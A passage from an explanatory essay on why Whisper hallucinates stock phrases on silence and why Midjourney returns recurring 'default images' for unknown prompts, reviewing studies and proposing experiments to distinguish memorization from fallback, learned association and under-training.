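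This is an inference, since no published count of Whisper's training data confirms it, but two findings make it more plausible. Radford and colleagues inspected data sources with high error rates and found many transcripts that were incomplete or out of step with the audio. They removed the worst sources, which their automatic filters had missed. Ngo, Deitke and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoASR*, collected 3 million hours of English audio with transcripts from the web to build an open counterpart to Whisper, and also found transcripts that were misaligned, incomplete or unrelated to the audio. They published a list of the recordings, so other researchers can count how often phrases like "thanks for watching" accompany silence in them.

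Such data may also make Whisper more likely to repeat itself, which it did in 9% of the outputs Barański and colleagues collected. When Ngo and colleagues removed every transcript with an immediately repeated line, they lost 40% of their audio. A small model trained on the rest made far fewer errors on ordinary speech.

OpenAI documented a similar case and identified its cause. Early versions of Whisper added plausible but usually wrong speaker names to their transcripts. The models had learned this pattern from the many training transcripts that included speakers' names, although a 30-second audio segment rarely reveals who is talking. Radford and colleagues eliminated the behavior by briefly training the models on transcripts without speaker names.

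If the cause is training captions paired with silence, "overfitting" is the wrong word, as it probably was for the translation models that learned wrong pairs planted in their training data. "Thanks for watching" would be a good guess at the quiet end of a new video from the same source, and that guess wouldn't depend on any one training video. Radford and colleagues also say that overfitting was not a large concern because the model went through the data only two to three times, but this is weaker evidence, since language models can memorize text before they overfit.

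Zolkepli's training experiments support the idea that the audio paired with the phrases matters more than how frequent the phrases are. The experiments compared 33 pairs of models. Both models in a pair trained on silence and noise with empty transcripts, but one also trained on about 23,000 synthetic recordings of a voice saying phrases from a list of Whisper's hallucinations. If Whisper wrote these phrases only because they are frequent, more examples of them should have made the problem worse. Instead, in 31 of the 33 pairs, the model with the extra recordings wrote words for fewer recordings without speech, even though a smaller share of its training examples had empty transcripts (47% rather than 77%). Training on the phrases with matching speech probably helped the models tell when the phrases are actually spoken.

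The phrases also recur across versions of Whisper. The GDELT Project's *What OpenAI's Whisper Teaches Us About The Dependence Of The Large Models* reports that large-v1 and large-v3 both added a YouTube-style farewell to the transcript of a recording that contained no such farewell. The phrases are therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run, but the versions are not independent. According to OpenAI's model page, *whisper large v3*, large-v3 was trained on 1 million hours of audio with transcripts from elsewhere and 4 million hours transcribed by large-v2, so it may have learned some of the phrases from large-v2.

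### Looking inside Whisper

Several groups have reduced these hallucinations by changing the network's internal activity. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala recorded the decoder's activity for two groups of recordings without speech, those that produced text and those that Whisper correctly rejected. They subtracted one from the other and found the few directions in which the groups differed most. During transcription, they removed those directions from the activity $h$:

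$$\tilde{h} = h - \alpha\,(hB^{\top})B$$

The rows of $B$ are the directions, and $\alpha$ sets how much to remove. With $h = (3, 4)$, a single direction $(1, 0)$ and $\alpha = 1$, the result is $(0, 4)$.

In large-v3 they removed 4 of the 1,280 directions at one layer. The share of sounds that produced text fell from 44% to 1.5% on new recordings from the same collection, and from 76% to under 1% on UrbanSound8K, which they had not used to find the directions. But the software then rejected 10.5% of clear speech recordings as silence. A gentler version, which acted only on recordings with some sign of silence, rejected 2.9% of clear speech and reduced the share of sounds that produced text from 44% to 8%.

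The same few directions matter for very different sounds, so these hallucinations seem to have a common cause inside the network. But the method works by raising the probability of the no-speech marker, which makes the software discard the text. It would remove a memorized sentence as easily as a default one, so we can't use it to find out where the phrases come from.

Wang and colleagues looked for the attention heads responsible for Whisper's hallucinations on recordings without speech. A head is a part of a layer that passes information between positions, and the ones they studied connect the token being written with the earlier text. They switched off the heads one number at a time, from 0 to 19. Switching off numbers 1, 6 and 11 together cut the hallucination rate on street noise from 99.97% to 24%, but raised the error rate on clear speech from 2.1% to 3.6%. Training only these heads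 on non-speech audio reduced the hallucination rate to 15.5% with almost no loss of accuracy on speech.

The paper attributes over 75% of the hallucinations to 3 of 20 heads, which makes the cause sound more local than it is. Large-v3's decoder has 32 layers with 20 heads each, and each of the three numbers evidently refers to one head in every layer, for a total of 96 heads out of 640. The numbering within each layer is arbitrary, so head 1 in one layer doesn't necessarily do the same job as head 1 in the next. The effects also weren't additive, since switching off heads 1 and 11 together worked less well than switching off head 1 alone.

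*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) reports that changing the encoder's activity, before the decoder has written anything, also reduces hallucinations. Since changes at different points in the model help, success at one of them doesn't show that the problem starts there.

Wang and colleagues also found that Whisper transcribed 55% of the street-noise clips as "so", a word that made up less than 4% of the outputs in the larger study. The two studies used different sounds and counted outputs differently, so Whisper's apparent default depends partly on how researchers test it.

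### Midjourney's default images

Simonen and colleagues call pictures default images when they closely resemble each other despite having unrelated prompts. They wrote 130 short prompts that they expected Midjourney not to recognize, including invented names such as "Shelan Creswell", misspelled words such as "tractoajrte", web addresses, abbreviations, known glitch tokens, and words in Finnish and Tagalog. They left out random strings and emojis, which often gave default images too, because they wanted prompts that people might use in earnest.

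The researchers used the same seed for every prompt, generated four pictures per prompt with Midjourney version 6.1, and sorted the 520 results by eye. Ten images recurred with small variations. One, which they named "Lady-Birdhead", shows a woman with a bird where a hat would be.

They then looked for the same effect in pictures that Midjourney users had made. They collected 189,432 prompts of at most 25 characters, with 757,728 pictures, from the company's public chat channels. After grouping similar pictures using CLIP embeddings, they discarded any group in which half or more of the prompts shared a word, or in which the prompts were too similar in meaning. This left 4,715 groups with 36,243 pictures, which they report as 4.84% of the total, although their counts give 4.78%.

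This figure is only a rough guide. Half the groups contained five pictures or fewer, and among 750,000 pictures some will look alike by coincidence. Many of the prompts were poetic or abstract phrases, so a dreamlike landscape may be a reasonable response rather than a sign that the model failed to recognize the words. The researchers also chose their cutoffs after seeing results from more than 100 settings, and they warn against treating the percentage as the overall frequency of default images.

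### Seeds, longer prompts and versions

When Simonen and colleagues kept a prompt but changed the seed, they got a different default image. The new images shared some motifs with the old ones, but they write that a viewer might not connect them. None of the ten images from the first experiment appeared among those collected from users, most of which had random seeds.

The opposite happened with DALL-E 2's bird phrase, where the subject stayed the same as the random choices changed. If Midjourney had attached a fixed meaning to the Finnish word *hevonen* ("horse"), such as a woman with a bird on her head, we would expect that subject with every seed. A picture that many words produce under one seed but not under another depends more on the seed than on any of the words. The fallback explanation predicts this for a generator that gets little information from the prompt.

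The prompts still had some effect. If Midjourney had ignored them and the seed had fixed all the random choices, all 130 prompts would have given the same four pictures. Instead, they gave ten recurring images and others that fitted no group.

Tests with longer prompts also suggest that unknown words provide a weak signal. When the researchers added an unknown word to a longer prompt of familiar words, the familiar words determined the picture and the default image disappeared. Adding a style such as cubism to *kinkku* (Finnish for "ham") changed the look but kept the motif. Two unknown prompts together still gave default images, but 20 together rarely did. The fragments of unknown words probably carry faint associations that add up, since 20 words that contributed nothing would still have given default images.

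People can also overlook what the model missed when the prompt they see uses familiar words. In a survey of 48 people, Simonen and colleagues showed a picture with the prompt for a woman in a white dress with a black raven on her head, but they had generated it with the made-up word "Greagoft" in place of "raven". People rated their satisfaction at 4.9 out of 7 on average, slightly above the 4.6 for another picture whose prompt had not been altered. A plain default image scored 2.4.

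Versions 6.0 and 6.1 of Midjourney gave very similar default images for the same prompts. Versions 5.1 and 5.2 gave more surreal images, which also had floating objects and people merging into plants or animals. In the larger collection, most major versions had their own recurring images, but versions 3 and 4 had some motifs in common. Simonen and colleagues suggest that these versions shared training data.

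Shared data would be enough to explain the similarity, since diffusion models trained on similar pictures can turn the same noise into nearly the same image without copying any of those pictures. A newer version may also have started from an older one's weights, as happened with Stable Diffusion. Either way, the shared motifs suggest a lasting tendency in Midjourney's models or data rather than an accident in one version. They don't show whether that tendency comes from many pictures or from a few memorized ones.

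### The researchers' explanation

Simonen and colleagues attribute default images mainly to the latent space, the internal space in which a model represents visual concepts. They compare it to a landscape where familiar concepts are mountains and hills that attract attention. A prompt the model doesn't recognize leads to the wide plains between them, which belong to no particular concept and produce images made of generic or frequent patterns. Random sampling adds variety, and "over-training or memorization of frequent training examples" can strengthen the tendency toward these patterns.

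Most of this is a version of the fallback explanation, and the tests with seeds and longer prompts support it. The researchers offer no comparable evidence for memorization, which would require matching a default image to particular training pictures. They suggest that the model produced "Lady-Birdhead" by learning from many portraits of women in feathered hats, by painters from Titian to Klimt, and replacing the feathers with a whole bird. If so, the image doesn't depend on any one portrait, which points away from copying.

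### What closed training data leave open

Simonen and colleagues could not check whether Midjourney's training data contained their words. Instead, they chose words that were rare or missing in a public index of 5.8 billion captioned pictures that developers often use for training. But Midjourney may have been trained on other pictures, and its training data surely included the name Facebook, which appears in one of the web addresses they tested. Calling a word unknown because it produces a default image, and then explaining the image by the word being unknown, would be circular.

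They also couldn't rule out that Midjourney rewrites prompts before its image model receives them. If a language model turned "tractoajrte" into a request for a surreal portrait, the default would come from the rewriting, not the image model. More pictures from the same website wouldn't distinguish these possibilities.

Whisper's weights are public, so researchers can change the network and measure the effect, but they can't count how often a phrase appeared in its training data. Nancy Qunqar's name could have appeared in the credits of thousands of films, in which case no single film matters, or in a handful of files that the model memorized. In either case, Whisper would produce the same Arabic sentence for the same silence.

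## Tests that tell the explanations apart

Some newer models are released with their training data, so outsiders can run tests on them that they can't run on Whisper or Midjourney. The table lists eight tests and what each explanation predicts. In it, "output" means whatever stays the same, such as a sentence or the recurring subject of the pictures.

| Test | Overfitting | Forced output | Fallback | Learned association | Under-training |
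|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the training data for the output | Near copy in one or a few examples | No copy | No copy, or very many | No copy, but many examples that share parts of the input | No copy |
| Train again with new starting weights | Same output | Often a different output | Same output | Same output | Different output |
| Train on non-overlapping data | Different output | Often a different output | Same output | Same output | Different output |
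| Remove a few suspected examples | Output disappears | No special effect | No special effect | No special effect | No special effect |
| Use more data or stop training earlier | Output disappears | No clear prediction | Output stays | Output stays | Output changes if the new data contain the rare token |
| Change the tokens or one part of the input | Output stays, then suddenly disappears | Unpredictable change | Output stays | Output follows the parts | Output disappears when common tokens replace the rare one |
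| Measure the input's effect on the output | Strong, from the cue | No clear prediction | Weak | Strong, from the meaningful parts | Weak or arbitrary |
| Train the model to decline | Output may stay for inputs close to a memorized example | Output disappears | Output disappears | Output stays for inputs with strong associations | Output may stay for tokens missing from the new training |

The predictions in the forced-output column are the vaguest because that explanation accounts for why a model produces a familiar kind of output, but not for which output it produces. It gains support mainly when the other explanations' predictions fail.

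### Searching for a copy

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool that searches the training data of the OLMo models for long, unusual passages that appear word for word in a model's response. It shows up to ten documents for each passage and takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical response. For the largest of these models, the tool searches 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. It uses an index that lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that follows, so it can find a passage without reading all the data.

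Liu and colleagues warn that a match between an output and a document doesn't show that the document caused the output. The number of matches is more informative, because a sentence found in one document may be memorized, while one found in thousands could be a default or a learned association. If nothing matches, the search can't distinguish the forced-output explanation from under-training. Guerreiro and colleagues matched some hallucinated translations to web data, but the inputs were ordinary sentences. No one seems to have published a search of this kind for responses to gibberish.

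For strings that occur in the training data, researchers can also compare a model's predictions with what followed the string there. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, did this for the Pythia models, using the formula

$$p(w \mid c) = \frac{\text{count}(c\,w)}{\text{count}(c)},$$

where $c$ is the string and $w$ the next token. If a string occurs 40 times and "the" follows it 10 times, the formula gives "the" a probability of 25%. For a fifth of the strings tested, the model's predictions matched the counts almost perfectly.

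Izzo also compared models from separate training runs. For the larger models, predictions from different runs were closer to each other than to the counts of what followed each string in the training data, so the runs agreed on something beyond those counts. This suggests a test for rare strings. Predictions that follow the counts point to the training examples, while predictions that differ from run to run point to under-training. The test doesn't work for most gibberish, because a string that never occurs in the data has no counts.

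Pictures are harder to search, since a near copy can differ from the original in every pixel. *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) released an image generator with 3 billion parameters, along with its code and data. Its controlled experiments use 168 million pictures from 12 public collections. Researchers could compute embeddings for them and inspect the nearest neighbors of a generated picture. Three of the collections contain pictures made by other generators, including Midjourney, so the i1 model may have learned some of Midjourney's default images as ordinary training examples.

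Someone judging by eye could also mistake a memorized picture for a generic default, because a memorized example may itself be typical. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) reports that models trained on artificial data memorized typical examples before unusual ones, even though no example occurred twice.

### Removing or planting examples

Attribution methods estimate which training examples influenced an output without retraining the model with each example left out in turn. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a method that adjusts the model to make it worse at producing a particular generated picture. The training pictures on which the adjusted model also gets worse are treated as likely influences. To check them, the researchers remove those pictures from the training set, train a new model from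 scratch, and generate again from the same prompt and noise.

In one test on 110 pictures from a model trained on about 100,000 captioned photographs, researchers removed the photographs suspected of most influencing each picture, retrained the model, and generated the picture again. When they chose the photographs with their most accurate method, the average CLIP similarity between the old and new pictures was 0.72 after removing the top 500 and 0.58 after removing the top 4,000. Removing either number of random photographs gave 0.79. Retraining changes a picture considerably by itself, so a removal test needs a comparison model trained without the same number of random examples.

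If removing five training pictures makes the output disappear, the model memorized it, but learned association is more likely if researchers have to remove thousands.

Tracing one picture with the accurate method took over two hours, so Wang and colleagues trained a program to imitate its rankings in about 19 milliseconds. To separate overfitting from learned association, we need to know whether the influence is concentrated in a few pictures or spread over thousands, which a ranking doesn't show. Wang and colleagues also applied the method to Stable Diffusion, but retraining the model to check the results would have cost too much.

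Other methods are useful in special cases:

- *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) estimates how removing a training picture would change the model's guesses on noisy versions of the generated picture. It is meant to avoid the cost of older methods, which can approach that of training the model.
- *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) compares small patches of generated and training pictures. This requires the training data but not the model.
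- *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) traces the subject, style and background of a picture to different training examples. It could show whether the comic-book style of "broomix" comes from the same pictures as the character.

Researchers can also plant examples in the training data, as Raunak and colleagues did with wrong translations. They could add a made-up word to the caption of one picture, then ten, then a hundred, to find how many it takes before the model draws the pictured subject when given that word. For language models, *TokenSmith* (2025) describes software that finds every occurrence of a phrase in the training data and lets researchers edit it.

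Removing training examples can't distinguish the forced-output explanation from under-training, because neither identifies particular examples to remove. I know of no published removal test that shows which explanation is correct for a single nonsense word.

### Training again

For language models, *PolyPythias* (2025) has already done much of the retraining. It added 45 training runs to the Pythia family, giving ten runs at each of five model sizes. Anyone could enter the same rare token into all ten models of one size. Different answers would suggest under-training, but identical answers would not distinguish overfitting from learned association, because all the models learned from the same data. The closest existing evidence is the user report that related OpenAI models answered "distribute" or "disperse" to a rare token, but those models were not independent.

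Researchers should check that the runs differ. Some smaller PolyPythias models were supposed to have new starting weights but the original data order. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that the original versions of these models shared both the weights and the order. The check on data order used rare tokens, because the set of embeddings not yet updated early in training identifies the order.

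This may affect earlier results. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used models of this kind and suggested that data order might matter somewhat more than starting weights. If it used the faulty versions, the runs meant to differ only in their starting weights had the same starting weights.

Training two models on non-overlapping data can separate overfitting from learned association, as the experiments with faces showed for pure noise, but it can't separate learned association from fallback, because two large samples of the same data contain the same associations and defaults. No one appears to have published this test on made-up words.

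Varying the dataset size and training time has the same weakness, but an output that disappears with more data and returns with longer training is a clear sign of overfitting. In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) confirmed with CIFAR-10 that larger datasets delay memorization and larger models memorize sooner. They also found that common measures of picture quality don't reveal memorization, because the generated pictures stayed equally close to the training data and to new data by these measures while the model began copying. The test therefore needs a direct search for copies or a comparison of losses on training and held-out pictures.

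Large models may need an impractical amount of training before they start copying. Bonnaire and colleagues also found that copying began after roughly 300 steps per training picture, and that doubling a network's width halved this number. The number of parameters grows roughly with the square of the width, so i1 corresponds to a network about 27 times as wide as their 4-million-parameter one. If this trend holds, i1 would start copying after about 1.8 billion steps on 168 million pictures, while the controlled experiments with its baseline ran for 500,000. This extrapolates a long way from small networks, and a model may memorize repeated pictures much sooner. Still, the estimate makes widespread copying in such a model unlikely, and it makes small models more practical for the size-and-time test. This test, too, has not been tried on nonsense prompts.

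### Changing the input and measuring its effect

Changing how a tokenizer splits a string is a good test of under-training because the text stays the same. Tang and colleagues did this with rare tokens in language models and fixed most failures. For made-up words in image generators, the obvious experiment is still to take a word that gives stable images, change one part at a time, and see how the images change. Fraser compared groups of words with different parts but did not run this experiment.

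Researchers could also keep the word but remove the influence of its parts on each other. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (2026) describes replacing each token's embedding with its average over many captions. For a made-up word, researchers could average each fragment's embedding over real words that contain it. If the same subject still appears, the fragments' usual associations are enough to produce it. Changing parts can't always separate learned association from overfitting, though, since a fragment may cue a memorized caption, as "coxen" might for a rare parrot.

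To measure the input's effect in an image generator, researchers can generate one picture with the made-up word and another without it, using the same noise. If the model ignores the word, the two pictures should be nearly identical. Zhang and colleagues gave the same noise to models with and without class labels and got similar pictures when both showed the same class, which suggests that the comparison would work even between models. A weak effect doesn't separate fallback from under-training, because a token with a very short embedding may also change the picture very little. Simonen and colleagues came close to this test when they gave Midjourney many unknown words with one seed, but they had no picture made without a prompt for comparison.

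Attention is harder to interpret. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) mentions DAAM, which uses attention to show how each prompt token affects a picture, but attention concentrated on a few tokens doesn't identify the cause of an output. This concentration is typical of hallucinated translations, and Raunak and colleagues also found it for memorized sentences, whose attention was much less spread out than that of random ones (an average entropy of 1.85 compared with 2.70).

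### Training the model to decline

Researchers have already trained Whisper to return nothing for silence and noise. They could turn this into a test by training a model to decline one kind of nonsense and then giving it other kinds. If it declines them all, the result fits both the forced-output and fallback explanations. If it declines "nkblq" but still draws forests for "skogum", then "skogum" probably has a strong association with forests.

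This test gives weaker evidence about causes than the others, because new training can suppress an output regardless of what caused it. The published results cover Whisper and a few small generators that learned to flag invalid inputs. Apparently, none cover an image generator given made-up words.

### The selection problem

All these tests assume that the output is unusually stable, but people usually choose a made-up word because it has already given striking results. In Fraser's control groups, 3 of 150 strings, or 2%, had perfect scores. If the same share of all random strings do, then among 200 of them we would expect

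$$200 \times 0.02 = 4$$

perfect scores, and the probability of at least one is

$$1 - 0.98^{200} \approx 0.98.$$

Someone who tries 200 random strings is therefore almost certain to find one that looks as if it has a hidden meaning. Fraser found seven perfect scores among the 200 words built from sound clusters. If the true rate were 2%, seven or more would turn up about 11% of the time, so the perfect scores alone are weak evidence that sound clusters matter. The difference in average scores is much stronger evidence. The 2% estimate also rests on only three strings, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 6%, which would give between 1 and 12 perfect scores.

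Some strings have a consistent effect for reasons nobody planned, and an experimenter may try one of them by luck. Testing matched control strings shows how common this is. The controls should have the same length, number of tokens and token frequencies as the word, because each of these could affect stability.

A word's stability has to be measured with fresh seeds, not on the pictures used to choose the word, because some words score well by chance. Suppose each picture of a word has an 80% chance of counting as a match, independently of the others. The probability of a perfect score on 16 pictures is then $0.8^{16}$, or about 3%. Among 200 such words we would expect five or six perfect scores, but with new seeds those words would go back to an average of 80%.

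Experimenters should also choose their measure of consistency in advance. If they accept any of five independent signs, each with a 2% chance of appearing by luck, a random string passes about 10% of the time. Among 200 random strings, about 19 would then pass, compared with about 4 if they had chosen a single sign.

### A proposed protocol for one made-up word

The following protocol is a proposal. It uses i1 because its weights, code and data are open.

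1. **Fix the rules.** Write down the word, the prompt, the sampler settings and the measure before generating anything. Search i1's captions and discard the word if it occurs there. Turn off the prompt rewriting that Zeng and colleagues recommend for short prompts, because a language model might replace the word with something meaningful.

2. **Choose the controls.** Use 100 matched random strings, 20 versions of the word with one part changed, 20 rare real nouns, the same word split into different tokens, and the prompt without the word. Together with the word itself, this makes 143 prompts.

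3. **Name the subject.** Generate 16 pictures for each prompt. Have raters who don't know the prompts name the most common subject in each set, then set these pictures aside.

4. **Test it on fresh seeds.** Generate 100 new pictures per prompt, using the same 100 seeds for all of them. The score is the share that show the subject named in step 3. With 100 pictures, the margin of error is at most about 10 percentage points. Continue only if the word scores higher than at least 95 of the 100 random strings. If the word won a search among 200 candidates, compare it with the winners of equally large searches among random strings instead.

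5. **Train 12 smaller models.** Remove near-duplicate pictures and split the rest into halves A and B. Train three models on A, three on B, three on A without the ten strongest suspects from an attribution method, and three on A without ten random pictures. Use the same three sets of starting weights in each group. Replace i1's ready-made text encoder with a new one for every model, trained only on that model's captions.

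6. **Repeat the main prompts.** Give each model the word, its respelled version, the prompt without it and the 20 real nouns, with 100 seeds each. If a model can't draw the real nouns, its response to the made-up word means little.

Overfitting would be the best explanation if the models trained on A draw the same subject, those trained on B draw something else, and removing the ten suspected pictures from the training data makes the subject disappear but removing the ten random pictures does not.

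If all six models trained on the full halves draw the same subject, the same-noise comparison can distinguish fallback from learned association. The result favors fallback if the pictures hardly change when the word is removed, and learned association if they do, especially if changing one part of the word changes the subject in the expected way.

If the six models disagree but each produces its own stable subject, the cause is probably under-training or forced output. Under-training is more likely if the word contains tokens that are rare in the captions and the effect disappears when common tokens replace them. If the tokens are common and removing suspects has no special effect, the result fits forced output, in which each model's subject is arbitrary.

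Two results would need further work. If none of the new models has a stable subject, i1's original text encoder may have caused the effect, and i1's release does not include the encoder's training data. If the models agree within each half but not between halves, and removing ten pictures changes nothing, the researchers should remove larger groups, because the output may depend on a few hundred pictures. That is more than strict memorization allows but fewer than we would expect for a broad association.

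Twelve runs like those of Zeng and colleagues would take about 28,000 hours on Google's TPU chips, since their more than 300 experiments took over 700,000 hours, or roughly 2,300 each. A rehearsal with a smaller model would take much less time. *MiniDog* (Esmailizadeh, Leng and colleagues, 2026) describes a small image generator that trains on 26,000 captioned dog pictures in 55 minutes on four consumer graphics cards, so 12 runs would take 11 hours.

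MiniDog also uses a ready-made text encoder and learns only 20 breeds, so researchers couldn't use it to find out why a made-up word produces images of birds, but they could check whether such a word always produces the same breed. If all breeds were equally likely, three unrelated models would produce the same one by chance once in 400 times.
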